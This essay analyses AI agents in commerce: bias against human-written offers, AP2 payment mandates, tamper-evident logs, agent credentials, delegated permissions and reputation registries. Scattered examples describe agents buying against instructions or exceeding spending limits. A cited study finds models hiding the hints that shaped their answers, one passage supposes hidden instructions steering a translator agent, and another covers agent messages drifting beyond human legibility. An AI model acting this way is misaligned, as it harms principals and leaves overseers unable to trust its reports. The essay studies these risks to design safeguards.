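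Researchers documented people's distrust of algorithms before today's agents existed. Bo and colleagues cite experiments from 2015 in which people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and a 2019 survey in which people trusted human experts more than algorithms in 77% of tasks. Attitudes may have changed since then, but if the distrust persists, a person may turn down a good offer from an agent that has treated them fairly.

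None of these studies measures cooperation, in the sense of keeping a bargain when one could gain by cheating. A direct test could use a repeated game in which both players gain from honest dealing but either can gain more by cheating. The model would face the same sequence of moves in every game, with its partner labelled as a person in half of them and as an AI in the rest. Until someone runs such a test on current models, the claim that agents cooperate more readily with other agents than with people is a guess.

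### Making offers comparable

If people lose out because of their writing style, the market would have to remove sellers' prose. Hiding sellers' names won't fix the problem, because the models in Laurito and colleagues' study favoured machine-written text even without being told who wrote it.

In the experiments in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose tools from a registry, a public directory in which each provider writes its own entry. Adding layers of praise such as "world-class" raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points in both models in the main study, at least as much as adding a specification that someone could check. Warning the agents about sales language helped only one of five models. The paper recommends putting capabilities and limits in structured fields, keeping sales text away from the agent while it chooses, and listing the tools in random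 order.

Leila would then fill in the same form as everyone else, giving the price, the machine's age, the length of the warranty and the delivery day. This looks like the most promising remedy for her first problem, although it can leave out what makes her offer good. If the form has no field for a promise to visit and fix the machine, agents will treat her like a seller who offers no help after delivery. The choice of fields therefore gives the form's designer real power over which sellers agents choose.

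Texts that have to stay in prose, such as résumés, can all be rewritten in one style, though this is a weaker measure. Such rewriting cut models' self-preference by a third to a half in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Żatuchin's review includes. Xu and colleagues told the screening model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. This reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%.

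They also tried a majority vote among the screening model and two small models with little self-preference, which brought the biases down to 30% and 23%. That is a large improvement, but a small model with no preference for machine prose may also be bad at recognising a good applicant, in which case the vote becomes fairer partly by becoming more random. An employer should check whether the panel still picks strong candidates before relying on it.

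### Time to answer and a way in without an agent

A response window helps people who reply more slowly than agents. The buyer's agent announces a closing time, collects offers until then and compares them in random order. When the retailer's scheduling agent needs someone to install Ruth's machine, it could leave the job open for an hour. Tom could then finish what he is doing, look at his phone and compete with a firm whose agent replied in two seconds. Exchanges can do something similar for whole markets by batching trades.

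*Magentic Marketplace* didn't test windows, but its results give a reason to try them. A window helps only if the agent compares all the offers at the end, and some models in the study made worse choices when they had more options. The length also has to suit the purchase. An hour's wait doesn't matter to Ruth when delivery is on Thursday, but it would make a two-cent data lookup useless.

Some people won't have an agent, or won't want one. Under a guaranteed channel, a seller or market would have to keep a way for them to buy directly, such as a website, a phone line or a counter. The terms matter as much as the channel's existence. If the website charges $580 for a machine that agents can buy for $540, or shows only what the agents have left, Ruth is worse off shopping for herself. A reasonable rule would require the same stock and the same starting price in both channels, though agents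 might still negotiate discounts. Small shops would need an exemption or help with the cost, because running two channels is much harder for Leila than for a large retailer.

If a channel gives people an advantage, agents will try to use it. Suppose a market reserves a tenth of its repair jobs for people who answer in person. A firm could open a thousand accounts and have software pose as a plumber on each one.

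### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one unique human being. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, perhaps with an identity document, a meeting or a physical measurement. The World project, for example, photographs people's irises. The issuer then puts a digital credential on the person's phone. When Tom joins the market for repair jobs, his phone proves that it holds a valid credential and produces a code unique to him and that market. If he tries to open a second account, his phone produces the same code and the market refuses. In a well-designed system, the market doesn't receive his name, and a different market receives a different code, so the two can't combine their records of him.

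A personhood credential stops one firm from posing as a thousand plumbers, provided the issuer gives each person only one. It doesn't show that the plumber is answering in person. He could enrol honestly and then let an agent answer every job, or rent his credential to a firm. A market that wants human answers would need further checks, which would annoy the people it is trying to help. Agent credentials instead identify the software and whoever is responsible for it.

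Proof of personhood can also exclude people. Those who lack documents or a suitable phone, or who are sensibly reluctant to have their eyes scanned, would lose access to a channel meant for everyone. Having several independent issuers would reduce that risk, but the same person might enrol once with each, which would break the guarantee of one account per person. The method is most useful where a market has to count people, for example to give each person an equal share of something.

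### Equal budgets and the envy test

Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a market could give everyone's agent the same starting budget. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who in 1981 imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources in an auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The division passes Dworkin's envy test if, once the auction ends, nobody would rather have somebody else's bundle than their own.

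Suppose Ruth, Tom and a potter named Priya share a community centre. The centre is auctioning one weekend with its van and four evenings in its workshop. Each person has 100 tokens, which have no use outside this auction. Ruth wants only the van. Tom and Priya each want only workshop evenings, as many as they can get.

The auctioneer announces prices and adjusts them until every lot has exactly one buyer. Ruth buys the van for 100 tokens. At 30 tokens an evening, Tom and Priya would each ask for three evenings, but only four are available. At 60, each could afford only one, and two evenings would go unused. At 50, each buys two, and every lot is sold.

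Ruth has no use for the workshop, and Tom and Priya have equal shares of what they both want, so nobody wants to swap. This follows from the prices, since each of them could have bought either of the other bundles for the same 100 tokens.

Now suppose the centre sells the lots one at a time to the highest bidder, starting with the evenings, and everyone sends an agent. The budgets are still equal, but Tom's agent is better. It has studied earlier auctions and expects Priya's agent to bid too much for the first lot.

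1. Tom's agent bids the first evening up to 79 tokens and stops. Priya's agent wins it for 80 and has 20 left.
2. Tom's agent buys each of the other three evenings for 21 tokens, one more than Priya's agent can offer. It has spent 63.
3. Ruth's agent, which has stayed out of the bidding so far, buys the van.

Tom has three evenings and Priya has one. She would gladly swap, so the division fails the envy test. They began with equal budgets and want the same thing, so the difference comes entirely from their agents. Tom's tactic could have misfired if Priya's agent had stopped earlier, but an agent that predicts its rivals well will do better over many auctions.

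Announced prices remove most of this advantage, because nobody has to guess when to stop. The centre could also give everyone the same bidding software and ask them only what they want. But with three people, one can still shift the prices by misstating what they want, and an agent that misunderstands the person it represents will ask for the wrong things.

Equal budgets also have to stay equal. If Tom can buy tokens with dollars, wealth again affects how much people can get. If he can open a second account, he has 200 tokens, which proof of personhood would help prevent. Equal budgets are therefore a plausible way to share something a community already owns, such as the van, but they would do little for Leila, whose customers pay in dollars.

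### People who work for agents

Some people will work for agents, and every disadvantage above can affect them too. An agent choosing a plumber may favour an application written by software or the first reply it gets, and it may split the work into jobs too small to be worth reading about. Bo and colleagues' betting experiment is also relevant, because an agent assigning a task has to choose between a person and a program. Their newer results are fairly encouraging for workers who are better than the software, as long as the agent can see those workers' records.

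People who get work from agents still don't have much influence over the market. Tom can refuse a job or ask for more money, and if he is the only plumber free on Thursday, the agent may have to agree. Somebody who checks photographs from home has far less bargaining power, because the agent can offer the job to the next person within seconds. Even Tom can bargain only over his own jobs, and he has no say in how the scheduling agent ranks plumbers or what happens to those who turn work down.

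Splitting work into small tasks can also hide its purpose. An agent might pay one person to photograph the entrance of a building, another to note when the guards change and a third to collect a parcel nearby. Each task looks harmless, and none of the three can tell whether they are helping a delivery company or a burglar. Their consent means little unless they can find out who the agent is acting for and what the larger job is.

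A market could give workers more say by naming the principal behind every job, explaining how its agents rank applicants, and letting workers question or refuse a job without dropping down the ranking. Those rules would protect Tom as a worker, but he would need something more to help make them, such as a vote on changes to the ranking or a representative who can negotiate with the platform for all its plumbers.

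## Records of agent dealings that people can read

Tom can't challenge how an agent ranked him, and Ruth can't dispute a purchase, unless someone can find out afterwards what the agents did. A useful record shows what the principal authorised, what each side offered, what they agreed and what then happened, including who took each step and in what order. Suppose Ruth's agent agreed to pay $640, and she raised its $600 limit to cover that amount. The agent exceeded its authority only if it agreed before she raised the limit.

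A company that promises a "transparent" agent could mean several things. Suppose Ruth wants to know why her agent chose the $540 washing machine.

- **The record exists.** The agent's provider has a file of every message the agent sent and received.
- **Nobody can alter it unnoticed.** If the provider edits the file after Ruth complains, an investigator can tell.
- **Ruth can understand it.** She gets a page in plain language, with the offers side by side, instead of 4,000 lines of code.
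- **It gives the agent's real reasons.** If the file states that the agent chose this machine for its reliability, then reliability really did decide the matter.

An agent's explanation of a decision may leave out something that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but a record should still label an agent's explanations and keep them separate from the facts. Many disputes depend only on facts, such as whether the price was over the limit.

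### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is mainly meant to produce records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the donation was announced on 28 April 2026. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing its payment specifications.

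For the current version, 0.2, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that it is infeasible to stop hidden instructions from misleading a model. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. The principal approves mandates on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, which must not use a language model.

There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the store checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card, and the companies that handle the payment check it. Both kinds can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions before the agent has found anything, while a closed mandate approves one particular order.

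A principal who is present at the end of the purchase signs the closed mandates herself. If she leaves the agent to finish alone, the agent signs them with its own key and attaches her open mandates as proof of its authority. The purchase then produces seven signed documents.

| Document | Who signs it | What it proves in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The principal, or the agent's provider on her behalf | Which products and stores the agent could choose |
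| Open payment mandate | The principal, or the agent's provider on her behalf | The limits on amount, payee and card |
| Offer | The store | The product, price and terms the store committed to |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | That the agent accepted this exact offer |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | That the agent approved this payment for this offer |
| Checkout receipt | The store | Whether the store accepted the order |
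| Payment receipt | The store's payment processor | Whether the payment went through |

Hashes link the documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if even one character of the document changes. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the store's offer, so a thief can't attach Ruth's payment approval to another order. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the offer's hash, checks that it matches the one in both mandates, confirms that the receipts refer to those mandates, and tests the order against every condition Ruth set.

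The principal's signature may be weaker evidence than it looks. AP2 accepts a signature made with a credential issued to the principal by an outside party. It also lets the agent's provider show the principal the mandate on the provider's own screen and then sign with the provider's key. In that case, the proof that Ruth approved the purchase comes from the company whose agent she is complaining about.

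AP2 also does not specify who must keep these documents or how an investigator would get them. A draft framework from EMVCo, which manages the standards for chip cards, could help. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a proposed service through which the parties to a card payment could register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it later.

### Running shoes in the wrong size

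Priya tells her agent to buy her running shoes for under $120. She wears a women's size 8, but the agent finds a size 9 in her order history, a present for her sister, and assumes that is her size.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that allows one product from one store. The product's title is "Trail Runner Blue", and its code ends in "womens_9". The open payment mandate caps the price at $119.99.
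2. Priya's phone shows "Trail Runner Blue, up to $119.99". She approves it with her fingerprint and puts the phone away.
3. The store signs an offer for the size 9 pair at $96, with no returns.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates. The store confirms that the product code matches, and the payment companies confirm that $96 is under the cap.
5. The shoes arrive and don't fit. The store refuses to take them back.

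Priya could easily miss the size. AP2's sample mandate, for a gold sneaker, includes the size in the product code but not in the title. A screen that also showed the code would have given her a chance to notice, though few shoppers read product codes.

The signed documents prove that someone approved this product code on Priya's behalf, that the store offered that pair without returns, and that the agent accepted. They don't show whether Priya asked for a size 9, because the agent turned her sentence into a product code and AP2 doesn't cover that step. An investigator can confirm that the agent kept to the mandate but can't tell whether the mandate matched what Priya wanted.

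The ban on returns wasn't checked either. The sample offer includes a returns policy, but none of the conditions that AP2 defines for mandates concerns returns. Developers can add one, but a store whose software didn't recognise it would have to reject the order. That would protect Priya, but the store would lose sales until its software supported the new condition.

Version 0.1 of AP2 came closer to recording what Priya meant. Its "intent mandate" could include a requirement for refunds and a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. A playback that read "running shoes, women's size 9" would probably have alerted her. Under version 0.2, the agent should still repeat the request back to a shopper who won't be present for the purchase, but there is no defined field for storing what the agent said.

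The guidance for version 0.1 distinguishes wrong purchases where the shopper approved the final order from those where the agent broke the mandate. Priya's purchase fits neither category, because she never saw the final order and the mandate already contained the mistake. Who bears the loss depends on each payment network's rules.

Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a similar gap. A shopper tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The store, the agent's provider and the payment service each hold an accurate record, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the shopper's request with the limits derived from it, and that the shopper approve those limits before the agent starts. This would answer the open question about Priya's shoes, since anyone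 could compare her sentence with the product code. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but Luitel points out that it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies' systems.

### Logs that reveal tampering

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change existing ones without leaving a trace. One way to build such a log is a hash chain. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, and the computer calculates the entry's own hash from its content and that earlier hash. Here is Priya's purchase as a chain of three entries, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer).

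| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya approves Trail Runner Blue, up to $119.99 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Store offers size 9 at $96, no returns | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Agent accepts the offer | b402 | 19fd |

Suppose the agent's provider later edits entry 1 to make it look as though Priya approved a size 9. The hash of entry 1 becomes e85a, but entry 2 still contains the original hash, 7c1e, so the edit is obvious.

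A determined provider could recalculate entries 2 and 3 as well. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in a different hash, perhaps 3ab7 instead of 19fd. If the store had kept a copy of 19fd, it could prove that somebody had rewritten the log. The protection therefore works only if the provider regularly gives the latest hash to someone outside the company.

A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when the provider wrote it, or that the provider left an event out. It fixes the order of entries only within one log, so if the store and the provider keep separate logs, the chains don't show whose entry came first unless the entries refer to each other.

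### Records that firms share

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) examines whether firms whose agents deal with each other would do better with a shared record. It begins with a case in which the parties keep separate logs. A supplier's agent makes an offer, a compliance agent approves it, the supplier revises the terms, and the buyer accepts. Every log is accurate, but nobody has checked the terms that the buyer accepted. To prevent this, each approval or acceptance has to identify the exact version of the offer it refers to, which a hash can do.

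Two researchers at IBM designed a system in which agents post signed messages over the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Their main example is an airline that needs rooms for stranded passengers and negotiates with three competing hotels at once. The protocol provided most of what they needed, including verifiable identities and references to exact versions, but it had no way to keep individual messages confidential.

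Confidentiality then removed most of what was shared, because no hotel may see another's prices. Each hotel can read only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline can see all three deals. The airline's bargaining can still leak information. If one hotel offers $90 a room and the airline asks a second for $88, the second learns something about its rival's offer. A simple filter can let through fixed facts, such as the number of rooms, but it can't limit what a hotel can learn from a counter-offer whose price depends on other hotels' offers.

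Eberhardt and Habiba think a shared record might still help inside the airline, where an agent or employee who joins late could reconstruct the decision from signed messages. They haven't measured this benefit, but they specify an experiment comparing a shared record with separate ones under equally good controls. Until someone runs it, competing firms have little reason to build a common record, because linking each pair's messages by hash gives them most of the evidence they would need in a dispute.

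A shared record is easier to justify among people and agents working on the same job. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) sets out a draft standard for such records. In one example, a support agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a refund credit large enough to need human review. The reviewer rewrites part of the reply, changes the amount and notes that it is a goodwill gesture. The new amount is above a second threshold, so another reviewer has to agree before an agent issues the credit.

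Many companies would keep only the final text. Under CHAP, an append-only log also holds the agent's draft, the exact changes, the reviewer's reason and the approvals, which can carry signatures. The log distinguishes an agent that declined to decide from one that ran out of time. An auditor could also see how people judged the agents' work, for example that reviewers reduce half of the credits one agent proposes. Two versions of the software pass the same compatibility tests, but the tests can't show whether an auditor would find the log easy to follow.

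### Acknowledging terms before a deal is final

A record is more useful if it prevents a bad purchase. One way to do this is a structured acknowledgement, a short form that the buyer's agent has to fill in before it can accept the store's offer. For each important term, the form shows what the store offers and which of the principal's instructions covers it.

| Term | Store's offer | Priya's instruction |
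|---|---|---|
| Product | Running shoes | "running shoes" |
| Price | $96 | "under $120" |
| Size | Women's 9 | None, taken from an old order |
| Returns | None allowed | None |

The last two rows show where the agent filled a gap by itself. A rule could let it go ahead when the gap is small but require it to ask Priya when the purchase is irreversible. AP2 already lets a store that finds a condition unresolved refuse the mandate and bring the shopper back to approve the final order. The store has some incentive to do this because returned shoes cost it money, but that incentive largely disappears when the sale doesn't allow returns, so the agent should also check for unresolved conditions.

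The form has to be short, because Priya will skim a form with forty rows as she would a website's terms and conditions. The agent could also fill it in wrongly, for instance by citing an instruction Priya never gave, so ordinary software should check each quotation against her original message. This check catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that the agent has misunderstood.

### Will agents keep using ordinary language?

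Most of these records are of little use to people if agents stop writing in a way people can understand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures that could weaken human oversight.

The best-known example of bots drifting away from normal English comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Facebook researchers trained two bots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The bots learned from human conversations, then practised for a score based only on the deal they got. When both kept learning from each other, their messages became less like normal English. The researchers solved this when they stopped updating one bot, so that the other had to make sense to a partner that still wrote as people do. Press reports that engineers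 had shut down a secret language in alarm were badly exaggerated.

A newer result suggests that the same pressure affects large models. In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and a fixed format, but none for readability. The model's written reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero was reasoning alone rather than trading, so this is only indirect evidence about markets.

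Shopping agents have less opportunity to drift. Different companies trained Ruth's agent and the retailer's agent separately, so the two share only ordinary language and published formats. Drift is more likely within a company that trains hundreds of its own agents on their combined profits. Nobody seems to have tested whether current agents drift over months of trading.

Engineers may also choose an unreadable channel because it works better. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a way for one language model to pass its internal data directly to another instead of writing a message. In the researchers' tests, this was about twice as fast as exchanging text and 3% to 5% more accurate. In markets, I expect deliberate choices like this to threaten readable records more than accidental drift does.

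Who can keep agents' messages readable depends on who runs the market. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems whose members agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can require its own agents to write readable messages, and a marketplace can make this a condition of membership. The marketplace could test members by giving a person some of their transcripts and asking what the agents had agreed. On the open internet, nobody can impose such a test.

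### Translation agents

A thousand negotiations a day are too many for anyone to read, even in plain English. In his February 2026 essay *Into the mist*, Jack Clark of Anthropic writes about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other, and proposes "translation agents" that would enter such places for people and explain what is going on. In a market, a translation agent might read a platform's records and tell Tom that he is getting fewer jobs because the scheduling agents have started to favour plumbers who accept within a minute.

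But Tom now has to trust another agent. Clark worries that such emissaries could be influenced by the agents whose messages they read. A scheduling agent's messages might contain hidden instructions telling the translator to describe the ranking as fair. Even without trickery, the translator might misread a message or leave out an important detail. If it runs on the same model as the scheduling agent, it may also share that agent's blind spots.

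The translator should have no power to spend money or accept jobs, so that an attacker gains less by misleading it. It should link every claim to an entry in a tamper-evident log, so that a person can check any part of its account. If it misreports 2% of deals, somebody who checks 100 deals at random has about an 87% chance of catching at least one error. If it misreports one deal in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. Spot checks can show that a translator is generally reliable, but they are a poor defence against an attacker who tampers with a few valuable deals, so a person should read the original records of valuable deals.

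### Readable records and privacy

A record that helps Priya can also reveal private information about her. Her conversation with the agent might mention an injury, and a store that saw her price cap could hold out for a higher price, as with Ruth's $600 limit. AP2 reduces the second risk by putting the price cap in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. However, AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a store that processes its own payments could still see the cap. It would see the cap too late to change the price of that sale, but could use it the next time Priya shops there.

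AP2 also uses selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal parts of a signed document and hide the rest. Suppose Priya allows her agent to buy from any of three stores. In place of each store's name, her signed mandate contains a hash of the name combined with a random value. To buy from one store, the agent gives it its own name and random value, and the store computes the hash and finds it in the mandate. Without the other two random values, the store can't check whether its rivals' names match the remaining hashes. The software can also add decoy hashes to hide how many stores are on the list.

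This method can show or hide the $119.99 cap, but it can't prove that the cap is at least $96 without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof can do this because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For example, suppose Tom is colour-blind and Priya has two mugs, one red and one green, that look identical to him. She wants to prove that their colours differ without telling him which is which. Tom holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Priya says whether he swapped them. If the mugs were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so 20 correct answers are strong evidence that the colours differ, but Tom still doesn't know which mug is red.

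Digital versions use mathematics instead of mugs. A payment company could prove to a store that the price was within Priya's signed cap, or a wholesaler could prove to an auditor that it charged every retailer the same price without revealing that price. AP2 doesn't specify such proofs, and they would add complexity. They also establish only the statement somebody chose to prove, so a proof that Priya's shoes cost less than her cap wouldn't show whether they were the right size.

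Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better for letting outsiders check a deal than for explaining it to the people involved. Priya should be able to read everything her agent did, including the exact words of its messages. The store needs only its own side of the deal and proof that the agent had authority. An auditor may need more, but could start with proofs and ask for the full record only when something looks wrong. Tom's case is the hardest because the record that would explain his ranking also contains other plumbers' prices and work histories. A platform could show him his scores and the rule that produced them, and prove that it applied the same rule to everyone else.

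## Agent identity and who answers for an agent's actions

A record may prove that an agent broke a promise, but someone then has to pay for it. Suppose Tom accepts a job installing a washing machine and drives across town, but the address is an empty lot. He wants $90 for the wasted trip. The offer came from a messaging agent working for a scheduling company's dispatch agent, which had taken the job from the retailer's agent. Agents have no money of their own, so Tom gets his $90 only if he can trace the offer back to the retailer or the scheduling company.

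### Where the chain breaks

The chain often breaks inside a single company. Programs usually log in to other programs with an API key, a long password for software. If the retailer's thirty agents share one key, the log shows that the retailer passed on Tom's job but not which agent did so. The retailer then can't switch off the faulty agent without switching off the rest. Other companies let an agent use an employee's login, so the log names the employee, who may not have been working at the time. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having identities of their own.

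Handovers between companies are another weak point. OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account, works well for one step of delegation. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that traces authority through several steps. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol, finds the same gap in the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. When one agent passes a task to another, neither protocol verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second agent's authority or records the handover. The dispatch agent could therefore have invented Tom's job without anything in the message showing it.

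### Identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that an agent or company creates for itself from a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other secret. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from the holder of the secret one. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that DIDs suit agents better than names issued by a central office, because people can copy and retire agents very quickly, on platforms that share no registrar.

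By itself, a DID shows only that the same key is in use as last time. A verifiable credential, a signed claim that others can check, can add who is behind the key. Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, describe three main roles in the web's standard for such credentials. An issuer makes the claim, a holder keeps it and shows it to others, and a verifier checks it. Tom's job offer could use two credentials:

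1. A business register checks the scheduling company's papers and issues a credential that links the company's legal name to its DID.
2. The company acts as an issuer too. It signs a credential stating that the dispatch agent works for it until Friday.
3. The dispatch agent, as holder, sends both credentials with the job offer.
4. Tom's app, as verifier, sends back a random number. The agent signs it with its secret key, which proves that it didn't copy the credentials from another agent.
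5. The app checks the issuers' signatures and the dates, and looks up whether either issuer has withdrawn its credential.

Tom now has a company name and knows where to send his bill. For the last check, an issuer can publish a long string of ones and zeros in which each credential has its own position. The app downloads the whole string, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential Tom is checking.

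Tom can't tell from these checks what the agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the "container", such as a key or a certificate, and not the model or its intentions. Just after Tom's app accepts the dispatch agent, a hidden instruction could mislead it, or its operator could replace the model with a cheaper one under the same DID. Ramil and colleagues would look for such swaps by comparing an agent's behaviour with its earlier performance. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that behaviour can identify an agent, since the same prompt may lead to different actions. Comparing behaviour might catch a change from a strong model to a weak one, but it would probably miss a model that behaved normally except towards a few victims.

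### Permissions that narrow and expire

Credentials can also include limits on what an agent may do. Under the usual principle, an agent can pass on some of its authority but can't add to it. In Tom's case, the permissions might look like this.

| Who grants it | Who receives it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | Its own agent | Arrange installations for up to $500 each, until Saturday |
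| The retailer's agent | The dispatch agent | Arrange plumbing jobs for up to $200 each, on Thursday |
| The dispatch agent | The messaging agent | Offer one job for $120, without making payments |

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how software can check such a chain. The software starts with the last permission and works back to the first, confirming at each step that the right party signed the permission, that it is no wider than the one above it, and that nobody has withdrawn it. The software repeats the whole check each time because a permission that was valid an hour ago may no longer be.

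Software can easily check that $120 is less than $200, but it can't determine whether "household repairs" is broader than "plumbing" unless the companies have agreed on definitions. Otsuka and colleagues report that the companies have no shared vocabulary for this. Limits can also add up. If the dispatch agent gives twenty sub-agents a $200 permission each, together they could spend $4,000 without any of them breaking its limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews methods that track shared limits as work goes on. These methods need somebody to keep a running total, which a signature can't do.

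Withdrawing a permission should also cancel every permission that depends on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes doing this automatically if an agent's reputation suddenly falls or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. But one agent may work for several principals. If the messaging agent also finds cleaners for a hotel, that work should continue after the retailer revokes the agent's permission. *VERA* (2026) therefore lets a principal revoke one link in the network of permissions while the agent keeps any authority it holds through other links. Revocation cannot undo actions already taken, such as Tom's drive across town, so a short expiry date and a low limit are still worth having.

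### Owner-bound and open registries

Tom's app may need a directory to find an agent before checking it. An owner-bound registry ties each agent to whoever is responsible for it. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes one that covers agents and the tools they use. It would store proofs of identity and ownership on a blockchain and keep frequently changing details on central servers. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that the card networks Visa and Mastercard are also developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol for identifying agents, with the payments company Ant International.

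Anyone can register in an open registry. The best-known design is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft standard from 2025 for agents that deal with strangers. It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings. An owner can't rate its own agent. Clients may attach proof that they paid for the service, but they don't have to.
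- The Validation Registry would let an agent ask a named checker to examine a piece of work and publish a score. The checker might repeat the task, and lose money if it lied about the result.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
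| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after excluding those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7% of the 173,000 registrations led to a usable service. The researchers had to infer which reviewers were fake, so they may have flagged some honest ones. Even so, ratings cost less than six cents to fake, so they are a poor reason to trust anyone with $500. Owners can get around the rule against rating their own agents by using a second wallet.

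The Validation Registry might have helped by checking the work itself, but it wasn't running during the study. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reports that it was still missing from the official release in September because its designers had withdrawn it for rework.

An owner-bound registry would make fake reviews riskier, since a real company would have to put its name to them. It would also suit Tom better, because an open registry may lead him only to a wallet address, which doesn't identify anyone he could sue.

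### Why a lasting identifier is not enough

An agent's identifier can stay the same after the owner or model that earned its reputation has changed. Singh notes that owners can sell ERC-8004 identities along with their reputations, so a fraudster can buy a clean history. An update to the underlying model can also suddenly change how an agent behaves. But the most serious weakness is that a cheat can abandon one identity and start another.

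Suppose a good reputation earns an agent's owner an extra $5 in each period. The owner has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents today. At any point the agent can cheat its customers and gain $30. If it then loses its reputation for good, the owner gives up $5 in every later period, which today is worth

5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.9³ + … = 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $45.

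Cheating gains $30 and costs $45, so honesty pays.

Now suppose that a new identity costs $2 and restores the extra income after two periods without it. Cheating costs only

2 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² = $10.55.

The owner gains $19.45 and can cheat again once the new identity's reputation is good enough. Cheating every third period indefinitely is worth about $72 more than honesty. To make honesty more profitable again, the market would have to make each new identity wait ten periods for the extra income. That would also hurt honest newcomers, such as Leila with her first sales agent.

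Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study this choice in a more general model. They distinguish protocol identity (an entry in a registry) from economic identity (the accountable person or firm behind that entry), and note that ERC-8004 provides only the first. In their model, an agent's reputation consists of its average rating and the depth of its record, which together determine how much business customers entrust to it. In each period, the agent can either earn an honest fee on that business or steal part of it and start again with a worse reputation.

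Their model adds something that the $30 example leaves out, which is that the prize for cheating grows with the agent's reputation. A trusted agent has more to lose, but it also has more of its customers' money to steal. If reputations change slowly and there are no deposits, temptation grows with reputation when

θ(1 − β) > f,

where θ is the share of the business that the agent can steal, β is the discount factor and f is the honest fee. Suppose an agent handles its customers' payments for a 3% fee and could steal all of the money, so that θ is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left side is 10%, well above the fee. Its customers' growing trust would make it more dangerous. The model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured these quantities for real agents, but it's a good reason not to let a high rating replace spending limits.

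### Would a deposit solve the problem?

If reputation is too easy to replace, a market can require an agent's owner to post a deposit, which the owner loses if the agent cheats. In the example above, a $20 deposit raises the cost of cheating from $10.55 to $30.55, which is just enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating.

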